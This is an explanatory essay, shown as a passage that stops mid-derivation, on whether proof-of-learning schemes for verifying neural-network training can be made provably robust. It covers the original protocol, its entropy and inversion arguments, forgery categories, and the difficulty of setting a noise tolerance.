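# Can proof-of-learning be made provably robust? Training verification and the missing theory of optimisation

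## What is proof-of-learning, and what would "provably robust" mean?

Proof-of-learning (PoL) is a way for someone who trained a neural network to show that they did. The trainer keeps a log during training, and a checker later repeats parts of the run from the log to see whether the results match it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first scheme of this kind.

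Proof-of-learning is needed because a trained network is a long list of numbers with no record of who computed them. Training can cost a fortune, but copying the result costs almost nothing, and a thief's copy is identical to the trainer's. Only the trainer has the history of how the numbers were computed, and a PoL log records that history in a form an outsider can check. The literature calls the party that claims to have trained the model the prover, and the party that checks the claim the verifier.

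Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim the same model and a court or similar body acts as the verifier. In outsourced training, a company spreads the work over machines it doesn't control and wants to check that they ran the steps it paid for. People who work on AI governance soon saw a third use: checking what AI developers have trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes inspectors who hold snapshots of a model's weights and demand a training record that would produce them. If the inspectors could reliably spot fakes, the developer would have to reveal the true data and settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that supplies training data and uses PoL to check that a developer trained on nothing else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists PoL among the ways to verify compliance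 with regulations and treaties. All these uses depend on logs being hard to fake, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved research question.

### Training, one step at a time

The numbers in the list are the network's weights, which fix what it outputs for any input. Training starts from random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long series of small corrections. One correction looks like this:

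Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ)

Here Wₜ is the full list of weights after t steps, and Bₜ is a batch, a small random set of training examples. L is the loss, a score for how wrong the network is on that batch, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. The minus sign moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η controls how far they move. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and a run usually takes many. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and the trajectory is the path from the starting weights to the final ones.

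PoL relies on the fact that the next weights depend only on the current weights, the batch and the settings. A verifier can therefore start in the middle of a run and compute forward from Wₜ and the next few batches, without knowing anything that came earlier.

Going backward from Wₜ₊₁ to Wₜ is harder, because it requires solving an equation in which the unknown Wₜ also appears inside the gradient, and nobody has a formula that does this for deep networks. Jia and colleagues hoped this asymmetry would make proof-of-learning secure.

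### The protocol

The prover's log has four parts:

- **Weights (W):** a checkpoint every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval.
- **Data indices (I):** for every step, which training examples went into the batch.
- **Data signatures (H):** cryptographic fingerprints of those examples, so that the prover can't swap in other data afterward.
- **Auxiliary information (A):** the learning rates, the optimiser, the architecture, the loss function and whatever else a replay needs.

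The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes or timestamps the result. Otherwise a rival could copy the log and claim to have published it first.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, the verifier runs a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) on each layer to check whether its weights look like draws from the declared distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own PoL. Without these checks, a thief could load the stolen weights, train for a few more steps, and claim that the initial weights happened to be very good.

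Next the verifier picks stretches of the run to repeat. Repeating all of them would take as much computation as training did, so Jia and colleagues have the verifier measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the Q stretches with the largest moves in each epoch. They expected evidence of a faked log to show up in those large moves.

For each chosen stretch the verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ, confirms the data against the signatures, and runs k steps of training. This gives a recomputed set of weights, W′ₜ₊ₖ, to set beside the logged Wₜ₊ₖ. The two will rarely match exactly, because hardware and low-level software add small variations of their own. So the verifier asks only that they be close:

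d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

The distance d is often the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Its value is the reproduction error, and the threshold δ is the largest error the verifier allows. The verifier accepts the log if every chosen stretch is within the threshold, and rejects the whole log otherwise.

The value of δ must exceed the largest reproduction error of honest runs, or some honest provers will fail. Jia and colleagues set the upper limit at a reference distance, which is the distance between two finished models trained with the same architecture, data and recipe for random starting weights, but with different starting weights and a different order of batches. Two models that far apart count as unrelated.

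Their measurements on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, show how wide that range is. The reference distance was about 71. When they replayed a single step, the result differed from the logged weights by about a thousandth of that distance. When they replayed the entire run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, the difference was about 95% of it. Because a faithful replay of a whole run ends up nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would, the verifier replays short stretches, each starting from a logged checkpoint.

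*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if applying the update rule to each logged state gives a result within a set tolerance of the next logged state. The verifier checks only some of the states, although the condition applies to all of them.

### How large is such a log?

ResNet-20, the earlier example, has about 270,000 weights and can be trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. With 128 pictures per batch, an epoch takes 391 steps, the last on a partial batch, so 200 epochs take 78,200 steps.

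With k = 100, the log holds about 782 checkpoints. Each weight takes four bytes, so a checkpoint is about 1.1 MB and the full set is roughly 850 MB. Logging every step would take about 84 GB. Saving once per epoch, which many engineers already do in case of a crash, would take a little over 200 MB. Jia and colleagues halve these figures by storing each weight in two bytes, with little loss of accuracy.

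Replaying one stretch of 100 steps from each of 200 epochs requires the verifier to run 20,000 steps, about a quarter of the original training. A shorter interval makes each replay more exact and requires less computation per replay, but it makes the log larger. Storage also grows with the size of the model. At a billion weights, the same 782 checkpoints would fill about 3 TB.

### Two jobs for one check

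*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by the original proposal's seven authors and one newcomer, distinguishes two things people want to learn from a log that passes verification. The first is that the logged steps are valid, meaning that SGD on the stated data leads from each checkpoint to the next. The second is precedence, meaning that the prover had the training run before anyone else could have made up a log for the finished model.

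These are distinct. Suppose a thief has the final weights of our ResNet-20 and finds another way to reach them, taking real gradient steps on real batches from a properly random start to exactly those weights, using a tenth of the computation that training took. A verifier who repeated all 78,200 steps would find nothing wrong, because the log is valid even though the thief didn't train the model. In the opposite case, a cheater writes down checkpoints that no training run produced, and the validity check fails to catch them because δ is too large or because the replay missed the invalid steps.

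A timestamp shows that a log existed on a certain date, so it settles a dispute over who came first only if the real trainer published before the thief did.

Different uses of PoL need different properties. A company checking its outsourced workers mostly cares about validity, while an ownership dispute is about precedence. Checks on AI developers need a stronger form of validity than is usual in the literature. The standard definition of a forged proof is a log that passes verification and costs less to make than honest training. This definition fits a thief, but it is poorly suited to a developer who trained on forbidden data, has already paid for the full run, and now wants a clean-looking log. Such a developer might willingly spend as much on the forgery as on a second run, so a guarantee that forging costs at least as much as training would do little to reassure an inspector.

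### What a proof of robustness would have to contain

Cryptographers judge a checking procedure by its completeness and soundness. Completeness means the verifier accepts honest proofs. Soundness means the verifier rejects forged proofs, except with a small stated probability. A verifier can achieve completeness alone by accepting every proof, or soundness alone by rejecting every proof, but it is difficult to achieve both at the same δ.

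*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking training runs in scientific work, defines both properties as probabilities. An honest record passes with probability at least one minus the false-positive rate, and any record that breaks the rules passes with probability at most the false-negative rate. The paper describes the guarantees for the part of the system that judges runs by their statistics as "empirically calibrated", meaning that the error rates were measured in experiments. Those experiments covered three kinds of cheating (reversed gradients, corrupted labels and fabricated runs), far fewer than the definition covers.

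A PoL scheme is provably robust if it has a soundness theorem that covers every cheater within a stated cost, under stated assumptions. Such a theorem would have roughly this form:

*For every cheater who knows K and spends less than C, the probability that the verifier accepts the cheater's log is at most p, provided that assumption X holds.*

Each of these letters has to be specified, and X is the hardest to specify. For K, Fang and colleagues assume the cheater knows the final weights, the architecture, the training data, the threshold δ, the number Q and the rule for choosing stretches, but not the intermediate checkpoints or the random choices made during training. For C, Jia and colleagues require that any forgery take at least as many resources, in expectation, as honest training (and, separately, that checking take no more than training). For p, they require only that the verifier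 catch forgeries "with high probability", and they give no number.

The claim "no attack we tried worked" also covers a set of cheaters, but only those using attacks the experimenters thought of. Jia and colleagues tried several ways of forging a log and found none that took less computation than training, but they had no formal analysis to cover the ways they hadn't tried. Zhang and colleagues then published a method that they reported took less. Fang and colleagues found that this method worked only under some settings of the verifier, and presented forgeries that took even less computation and worked across settings. The original findings still held for the attacks tested, but they couldn't support a claim about all attacks.

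Complete definitions of soundness do exist for related problems. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a cryptographic proof of training. A cheater succeeds by getting a proof accepted for a model that the stated algorithm did not produce from the committed data and random choices. Committing to data means publishing a fingerprint of it that one can't later match to anything else. The definition requires that every cheater whose running time is polynomial, roughly every feasible one, succeed with only negligible probability. This means that the probability falls faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter, such as key length, grows. Computation enters the definition only as a limit on the cheater's running time. The definition concerns validity, so a thief who found a genuine training run that reached the stolen weights with little computation would satisfy it.

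In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) prove theorems of the same general form for a scheme that records fingerprints of the weights at each update and replays a random sample of updates. An honest trainer's record always passes. A record with at least a given number of false updates passes with a probability below a bound that depends on that number and on the scheme's settings. The theorems cover any cheater that runs in polynomial time and can't break standard cryptography, and they require the replay to be exact, with no tolerance for noise. For the fast version of their system, Liu and Sharma also state an assumption that readers may well doubt, which is that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised piece of software running on the trainer's own machine.

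### The comparison with proof-of-work

PoL takes its name and some of its aims from proof-of-work, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced as a defence against junk email. Proof-of-work is meant to make a sender use some computing time before a server accepts a message. A typical version relies on a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short, unpredictable output. The server sends a fresh random string, and the sender must find a number that, when hashed together with the string, gives an output beginning with, say, 20 zero bits. If trial and error is the only way to find the number, it takes about a million attempts on average, while the server can check the answer by computing one hash.

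The answer is evidence of work because the function is one-way. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the sender can't pick a suitable output and work back to an input that gives it. This is an assumption too, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. But it is a short assumption about a fixed, public function that cryptographers have spent years trying to break, and it covers every cheater with a feasible amount of computing power. Because the string is fresh, the sender also can't copy an earlier answer.

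Fang and colleagues read the original proposal as a hypothesis that gradient computations can serve as the one-way function. The analogy is weak in several ways. People chose gradient descent because it finds good weights, and nobody designed it to be hard to reverse. A hash puzzle rejects near misses, whereas a PoL verifier accepts any error up to δ. A thief forging a log also has the final weights already and needs to invent only the training steps that lead to them.

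PoL therefore needs other assumptions in place of the one-way function, and Fang and colleagues identify three. The first two concern validity. The reproducibility assumption is that repeating an honest step gives the same result up to a known small error. The representativeness assumption is that some small set of steps exists whose validity implies the validity of all the others, so that a verifier can safely skip the rest. Precedence depends on the third, the cheapness assumption, which is that nobody who holds the final weights can make a valid proof with fewer resources than honest training is expected to take. Fang and colleagues trace all three to open problems about how deep networks train, and conclude that nobody can build a provably robust PoL without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. This is weaker than an impossibility theorem, because it doesn't show that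 those problems can't be solved or that every PoL scheme depends on them.

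## What did the original security argument prove, and what did it only measure?

Fang and colleagues arrived at their three assumptions by working through the security argument in the original proposal. In the abstract of that proposal, Jia and colleagues write that their "analyses and experiments show" that forging a log takes at least as much work as gradient descent. In the body of the paper, they present this as a conjecture and say they know of no way to prove it formally. The paper's two theorems concern how many different paths a training run could take, and neither establishes how much work forgery requires.

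### Do honest logs pass?

Jia and colleagues call completeness "correctness". They argue that the verifier sets δ above the error that hardware and software cause, so an honest log stays within δ. This holds by construction if the verifier has estimated the error well.

It has to be estimated very accurately, because an honest log must pass every check. If the errors are independent, as they assume, and each replayed stretch passes with probability p, then a log with n checks passes with probability pⁿ. Checking the five largest moves in each epoch of the 200-epoch ResNet-20 run takes 1,000 checks. At p = 99.9%, almost two in three honest provers would fail. For 99% of them to pass, p must be about 99.999%. A model that started from another model also needs a passing log for its ancestor, so long chains of fine-tuned models make the problem worse.

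Whether any δ is large enough to accept honest runs and still small enough to be useful has to be measured. On ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on images in 100 classes, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.2% of the reference distance, and replaying the whole run gave about 82%. Like the ResNet-20 results, these figures support checking training in short stretches. Both sets of results come from image classifiers, and the paper contains no prediction of the errors on other networks.

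### The entropy argument

The first theorem starts from the training step with a noise term added:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ) + zₜ

Here zₜ is the noise from the hardware and low-level software at step t. Jia and colleagues fix the order of the batches and assume the noise terms are independent of one another and identically distributed. The derivation also requires the noise to be independent of the weights.

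Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes each value x with probability P(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

This is roughly the number of bits needed, on average, to record which value came up. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Once Wₜ is known, the only uncertainty left about Wₜ₊₁ is the noise, so each step adds the entropy of the noise, H(z), to the total:

H(W₀, W₁, …, W_T) = H(W₀) + T · H(z)

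The entropy of the trajectory therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps (Theorem 1). Because entropy is a logarithm, the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially. If the noise contributed just one bit per step, a run of 78,200 steps could take 2⁷⁸²⁰⁰ paths.

Fang and colleagues call the assumption about the noise oversimplified, and it probably is, since rounding errors depend on the numbers being rounded. This matters little for the theorem. If the noise changes from step to step, the total is a sum of unequal terms, but it still grows as long as those terms don't shrink toward zero. The assumption matters more for the verifier, because a single fixed δ makes sense only if the noise stays about the same size throughout the run.

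A larger problem is that entropy measures how many trajectories there are, but not how far apart they are. Random noise in the last digit of every weight would produce an enormous number of trajectories, so close together that any reasonable δ would cover them all. So a verifier can't use Theorem 1 to predict how large the reproduction error will be after k steps.

The 95% error on ResNet-20 is larger than simple accumulation of noise would produce, although Jia and colleagues treat it as support for the theorem. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, and that square root is about 280 here. Single-step errors of 0.1% would then add up to about 28% of the reference distance. This estimate is rough because the 0.1% is rounded, but it suggests that training amplifies small differences, an effect the theorem does not include.

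Theorem 2 states that reversing the same process, starting from the final weights, involves at least as much entropy as running it forward, with equality only if the later weights fully determine the gradient at the step before. In this form the theorem is doubtful, because the joint entropy of a list of quantities doesn't depend on their order, so an honest run has the same entropy in either direction. The theorem could instead be about a different process, in which a thief chooses new batches on the way back. But the derivation adds the entropy of the noise to the entropy of the gradient, which requires the two to be independent once Wₜ is known, and they aren't, because Wₜ is the result of both.

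This does little harm to the scheme. Equal entropies are enough to rule out a thief who wants to recreate the trainer's exact log, because the chance of hitting one particular path among so many is still negligible. But most thieves don't need that path. They can use any valid path to the stolen weights, and the large number of paths doesn't prevent them from finding one.

### Running gradient descent backward

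The cost argument is separate from the entropy argument, and the scheme's security depends on it much more. To undo one training step, a thief must find weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁, B) = 0

The thief knows Wₜ, may choose the batch B, and must solve for the previous weights Wₜ₋₁. Repeating this from the final weights produces a log in reverse, which has to end at weights that look like a random start. Since nobody has a formula for the solution, the thief needs a numerical root finder, a program that proposes an answer, measures how far it is from satisfying the update equation, and improves it. Each measurement requires a gradient, which takes nearly all the computation in a training step. Undoing T steps therefore takes at least as much computation as performing T steps of the same kind.

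That argument about root finders is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out undoing fewer, larger steps. Jia and colleagues had no proof against this, so they tested it. They compared three root finders on a tiny model of the Iris flower data and chose the Newton–Krylov method, which converged fastest. Then they trained LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, for five epochs and tried to undo 50 steps at a range of learning rates, repeating each experiment 35 times.

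At learning rates above 0.0001, the recovered steps soon stopped being valid, meaning that a real training step from the recovered Wₜ₋₁ no longer led to Wₜ. The root finder also needed at least about ten times as many gradient evaluations as training at every learning rate tested.

When repeated on the larger networks, the 50-step test gave errors of 4.8% of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% for honest single steps. But the paper allows the verifier to set δ anywhere between the largest honest error and the reference distance, and a δ of a tenth of the reference distance would have let errors of this size through.

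The check on the starting weights did better. It was tested on models trained for only 50 steps, with all 50 then undone, which should have led back to something like a fresh random start. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives each layer a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the layer really came from the declared distribution. Elsewhere in the paper, a layer fails below 0.01, and one failing layer is enough to reject the start. On CIFAR-10 the average p-value was 0.044, but the smallest was around 10⁻²⁸. On the 100-class images even the average was below 10⁻¹². The test is so strict that honest training moves ResNet-20 out of the declared distribution after about seven steps, and ResNet-50 after one.

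Fifty steps is less than a tenth of a percent of the ResNet-20 run, and all the inversion results come from one root finder, which Jia and colleagues left for others to improve. They conjecture that inverting a run by numerical root finding always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. The experiments are consistent with this, but they mostly show that this particular program was slow and inaccurate.

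### Working forward from a new start

A thief could also start from new random weights and try to steer toward the stolen ones. Jia and colleagues tested a forgery that joins two unrelated logs, one that starts properly and one that ends near the stolen model. The join creates a jump about as large as the reference distance, far larger than any real update. A verifier who replays only the largest update in each epoch will find it, while one who replays the same number of steps at random has about a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. This is good evidence against that forgery, but they noted that a cheater who knew Q, the number of largest updates checked per epoch, might evade the check.

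An attacker could also add a term to the loss that pulls the weights toward the stolen ones. A verifier who inspects the log would catch this, because the log must declare the loss, and this loss contains the final weights before the run has reached them. The definition of honest training in *Training Witnesses* rules out such tricks more generally by limiting the length of the training program, so in practice the information used in training has to come from the data.

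Jia and colleagues argued that a thief can't use gradient methods to find training data that moves the weights toward the stolen ones, because the distance between the current weights and the stolen ones doesn't depend on the data and so gives no gradient to follow. This argument is wrong because the weights after the next training step do depend on the data. However, Fang and colleagues later optimised training data for this purpose and failed to get close enough to the stolen weights, which gives the original conclusion some experimental support.

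### What the inversion bound doesn't cover

The bound compares undoing a run with performing the same run, so it does not cover a shorter run to the same weights. A thief who reached the stolen weights in a tenth as many valid steps would still compute at least one gradient per step, as the bound requires, but would use nine-tenths less computation.

Jia and colleagues tried to close this gap by arguing that one can produce a sequence of weights either forward or backward, and that they had examined both. But a log is just a file, so a cheater can fill in its checkpoints in any order and needn't compute a gradient for most of them. Fang and colleagues later passed verification with forgeries that contained checkpoints of this sort.

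The original paper leaves open how many valid training histories a set of weights can have, though its experiments led the researchers to suspect that several training paths pass through the same weights. Later research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, addresses a related question. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that forgeable data sets can exist for SGD, meaning that batches from one data set can account for updates that a trainer computed on another. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of substitute batches. Both results undermine the idea that a training step has only one possible explanation, but they keep the logged weights and change only the data, so they don't give a thief a way to fake a training run with little computation.

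A cryptographic reduction avoids listing methods of cheating. The cryptographer supposes that some cheater succeeds, by whatever means, and uses that cheater to build a program that would solve a problem believed to be infeasible, such as inverting a one-way function. If the problem really is infeasible, no such cheater exists. The reduction is "black-box" if it works without knowing how the cheater works.

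*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), for example, starts from a protocol in which a verifier sends random challenges, and replaces the challenges with the outputs of a hash function so that the prover can produce a certificate alone. The reduction converts any cheater who can fake a certificate into one who can cheat in the original protocol. This bounds the cheater's chance of success in terms of the number of rounds and how many times the cheater can evaluate the hash. The argument still applies when the cheater knows the entire distribution of the data. The definition of soundness in *ZKBoost* (2026), a scheme for proving the training of XGBoost models (collections of decision trees), is just as broad. It requires any prover who outputs a valid proof to know a data set and a model that the stated algorithm derives from it.

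A comparable theorem for PoL would show that any way of forging a proof with less computation than training could be used to solve a problem that people already had reason to think was hard. Jia and colleagues give a lower bound for one family of forging methods and report several failed attempts with others, but they don't link forgery to any such problem.

### Four kinds of forgery

Jia and colleagues sort forgeries into four categories, and the support for dismissing them is very uneven.

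| Category | What the thief produces | Ground for dismissing it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the trainer's own log | The chance of hitting the same trajectory is negligible | Theorem, given the noise assumption |
| Stochastic | A different but valid log for the same weights | Inversion costs at least as much as training and misses a random start | Conjecture, with experiments |
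| Structurally correct | A log with invalid steps that passes anyway | The false step is among the largest, so the verifier replays it | Experiment on one forgery |
| Distillation-based | A valid log for an altered model that performs about as well | A pruned or fine-tuned copy doesn't have random starting weights | Assertion for pruning; the joined-log experiment for fine-tuning |

The only category of attack covered by a theorem is the one a thief has least reason to attempt, since the verifier will accept any valid log. The argument for dismissing the last category also doesn't cover every attack in it. A thief might train a fresh network to imitate the stolen one, starting from properly random weights, and keep an honest log of that training. The original paper concedes that PoL can't connect a model to a copy made this way, and Fang and colleagues leave the category out of their analysis.

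### The three assumptions

Fang and colleagues give the three assumptions that would have to be true for these dismissals to hold against every cheater. Each one replaces a specific part of the original argument.

The **reproducibility** assumption replaces the claim that honest logs pass. It allows the verifier's validity check to accept honest steps despite the noise. Formally, it requires only that some δ bounds the reproduction error at every step of an honest run. A large enough δ would satisfy this trivially, so the assumption is useful only if δ can be small. How small it can be is an open question about noise.

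The **representativeness** assumption replaces the rule of replaying the largest updates. Under this assumption, any log of T steps has a subset of fewer than T steps that contains an invalid step whenever the log does. This is meant to reduce the computation needed to check validity. Read literally, the assumption is almost trivial, because any invalid step is such a subset by itself. It is useful only if the verifier can find the subset with less computation than replaying the whole log would take.

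**Cheapness** replaces the conjecture about inversion, and it serves precedence. For every algorithm that turns the training data and the final weights W_T into a valid log, it requires that

E[cost of the algorithm's log] ≥ E[cost of an honest log ending at W_T]

This assumption is far stronger than the original conjecture because it covers every algorithm, not only root finders. But it applies only to valid logs. If a forger can get invalid steps past the verifier, forgery can take almost no computation even if the assumption is true.

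## Can the tolerance for numerical noise be set provably?

The reproducibility assumption is useful only if δ can be small. Proving that a particular δ covers honest errors and still excludes false steps requires knowing how large honest errors can become, which depends on where they start and how they grow during training.

### Why two machines disagree

A computer stores each weight as a floating-point number, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format). It rounds the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. In the 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

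A training step consists mostly of long sums. The gradient is an average over the 128 pictures in a batch, and every layer of the network adds up many products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums among thousands of parallel threads and combines the partial results. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on the programming language of that name, lists several reasons why repeated runs can differ in PyTorch, a widely used training library. Some operations add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. The underlying libraries choose among several routines for the same operation while the program runs, and a software upgrade can change that choice even when the user's code does not change. For some operations, the only fast routine gives slightly different results each time.

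Numerical noise also depends on the chip. *EigenAI* (2026), which presents a system for repeatable inference (running a finished model), notes that Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips differ slightly in how they round and in how they combine a multiplication with an addition. The system avoids this problem by requiring a single type of chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GPU results exactly on ordinary processors. This is difficult because programmers can see only part of how the GPU's matrix-multiplication units (Tensor Cores) handle numbers. A verifier would need those hidden details to calculate the prover's noise from first principles.

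A tolerance can be proved for a single operation. When a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about n · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural-network computations by repeating them, uses theoretical bounds for single operations, along with thresholds based on measured errors, which are tighter. The theoretical bounds are looser because they must allow for all the rounding errors having the same sign, whereas in practice many cancel. Over a training run, the gap between the worst-case bound and the actual error can become very large, because each step also acts on the errors from earlier steps.

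### How an error grows

Suppose the prover's weights and the verifier's weights differ by a small amount e along some direction. If both take the same SGD step, the difference becomes approximately

e′ = (1 − ηh) · e

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction, meaning how fast its slope changes. If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the difference shrinks. If h is negative, as it is near the top of a hill, or if ηh exceeds 2, the difference grows.

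As an illustration, suppose rounding adds a fresh error of 10⁻⁷ at every step, always in the same direction. If the curvature keeps old errors from growing, the total after 20 steps is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. If each step instead triples the error already present, the total after n steps is

10⁻⁷ · (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ⁻¹) = 10⁻⁷ · (3ⁿ − 1)/2

This comes to about 0.003 after 10 steps and about 174 after 20, more than twice the reference distance for ResNet-20. A real network wouldn't keep tripling its errors for that long, because the approximation fails once the difference is large. But the precision of the arithmetic doesn't determine δ, because in this example the same rounding error leads to totals that differ by a factor of almost 100 million, depending on a growth factor that the verifier doesn't know.

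The available measurements are consistent with this. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. When Jia and colleagues replayed stretches of 12 steps, the learning rate had little effect on the reproduction error until the rate reached 1, when the error rose sharply. They suggested that training becomes unstable at that rate, so that a tiny difference leads to distinct weights within a few steps. The growth factor would also predict this, although they didn't measure the curvature.

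They also tried PyTorch's deterministic option, which replaces some of the noisy routines. With it, the error from replaying a whole ResNet-20 run fell from about 95% of the reference distance to 57%. The error didn't fall on ResNet-50, probably because the option doesn't cover the main source of noise there. On ResNet-20, replaying a single epoch at a time without the option gave a smaller error than replaying the whole run with it. Even when replaying short stretches, the verifier needs to know how much errors grow within each one.

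Recent measurements of numerical noise are mostly about inference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the accuracy of language models varies with the number of GPUs, the batch size and the number format. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model with 8 billion weights had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points when the model ran on four GPUs in a 16-bit format. Small numerical differences can therefore have visible effects, but a spread in accuracy can't be converted into a value of δ. Nguyen and colleagues measured training noise in 2026, but only on networks of at most 500,000 weights, and they didn't compare types of chip. A verifier with H100s who wants to check a large training run done on A100s therefore has little published data to work from.

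### The verifier's trade-off

Fang and colleagues treat checking a single training step as a detection problem. Raising the tolerance δ lets more honest steps pass, but also more false ones.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) gives a measured example from outside training. The experiment repeated a language model's answers to questions and accepted a repeat if it was similar enough to the original. It used half of the questions to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. On the test half, the check accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched answers, and no threshold separated the two groups completely. An earlier version reported perfect separation, partly because it chose the threshold on the same pairs it scored. The mismatched answers were answers to other questions, so the 1% false-acceptance rate doesn't apply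 to answers written to pass the check.

For PoL, Fang and colleagues prove that a best threshold exists for each of the two goals. Their Lemma 1 covers honest steps. If a prover repeated one step from the same checkpoint many times, noise would scatter the updates around their mean. The lemma assumes that this scatter has a smooth distribution, so that no single point or thin surface carries any probability. Then for any required acceptance rate τ, there is a smallest threshold δ₁ such that a ball of radius δ₁ around the mean contains a share τ of the honest updates.

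The proof starts with a ball of radius zero, which contains none of the probability. As the radius grows, the share inside rises continuously toward 1, so it must reach τ at some radius, and δ₁ is the smallest such radius. The result holds for all the usual measures of distance, including cosine similarity, which compares directions.

Lemma 1 has two minor gaps. If the noise has no upper limit, no finite ball contains all of it, so τ must be below 1. Computers also store only finitely many different numbers, so the distribution can't really be smooth, but a smallest threshold still exists if the ball must contain a share of at least τ instead of exactly τ. In statistical terms, the lemma means that the distance from the mean has quantiles, just as there is a smallest height that at least 99% of a country's people don't exceed.

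Lemma 2, the counterpart for false steps, assumes that the false updates at a checkpoint also follow a fixed, smooth distribution. Then, for any tolerated false-acceptance rate λ below 1, there is a largest threshold δ₂ at which the verifier accepts at most a fraction λ of false updates.

A threshold can satisfy both requirements only if δ₁ is no larger than δ₂, in which case any threshold from δ₁ to δ₂ does. Fang and colleagues concentrate on finding δ₁, because δ₁ satisfies both requirements whenever any threshold does.

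The weak point of Lemma 2 is its assumption that false updates follow a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for accidents, such as a faulty chip in an outsourced training job, but a cheater can react to the verifier's choice of δ. For each fixed distribution, some δ keeps the false-acceptance rate down to λ. Soundness needs a single δ that does this for every distribution a cheater might choose. No δ above zero can, because a cheater who knows δ can put every false update inside the ball.

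An update inside a small enough ball is close to the honest update, so accepting it may do no harm. But security depends on how much a cheater can gain from many small deviations, and neither lemma bounds that gain.

### Why existence isn't construction

To calculate δ₁, the verifier would need to know the distribution of honest noise at the given checkpoint, on the prover's hardware and software. Fang and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Their definition also lets the threshold change from step to step with the weights and the training settings, since nothing guarantees that the noise stays the same size. Each of the 78,200 steps in the ResNet-20 run could then need a different threshold.

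The verifier could try to estimate a threshold by repeating a step many times. But with 1,000 checks per log, honest steps need a pass rate of about 99.999%. To be 95% confident of that rate, the verifier would need about 300,000 repeats without a single error above δ. Testing just one step this way would take almost four times as many steps as the whole training run. Pooling errors from different steps would reduce the work, but only if the noise has the same distribution throughout the run.

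Even that many repeats would measure only the verifier's noise, and the prover's machine may behave differently. If the verifier adjusts δ to the hardware that the prover declares, the prover gains some influence over the tolerance. The verifier also does not know the mean update at the centre of the ball, so in practice it compares the log with one noisy replay.

Jia and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance δ in practice by letting the law prescribe an acceptable range or by setting δ to the average size of a few updates during training. Neither method derives δ from a calculation of the noise, and the second makes δ about as large as the movement it is supposed to check.

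### How much room the smallest threshold leaves

Suppose, as an illustration, that the verifier somehow knew the noise exactly. Each of the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The squares of these errors add up, so the typical distance from the mean is

σ · √270,000 ≈ 520σ

With this many weights, the distance varies by only about 0.7σ either way. A ball of radius 523σ would therefore accept more than 99.999% of honest updates, and a much smaller ball would accept almost none.

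The same ball accepts an update that a cheater has shifted by 520σ in one chosen direction. Honest noise would exceed 5σ in a direction fixed in advance less than one time in a million. The distance test can't tell the two apart because it adds up the error over all the weights and ignores how that error is distributed among them.

Comparing the log with a noisy replay instead of the true mean doesn't help. The typical honest distance rises to about 735σ, because the log and the replay both contribute noise. A cheater who adds no noise to the logged update can still shift it by about 520σ and stay within that distance.

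Real noise is unlikely to be independent across weights, because many of them depend on the same sums. A verifier who knew how the noise was distributed could replace the ball with a tighter region and look for errors in suspicious directions. Doing so would require a model of the noise, which a theory of optimisation would have to include.

### Forged logs that passed a fixed threshold

A fixed δ has a more basic flaw, which has nothing to do with the shape of the noise. Let g be the move between two logged checkpoints and g′ the move that the verifier recomputes from the same starting point. The size of a difference is never more than the sum of the two sizes:

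‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

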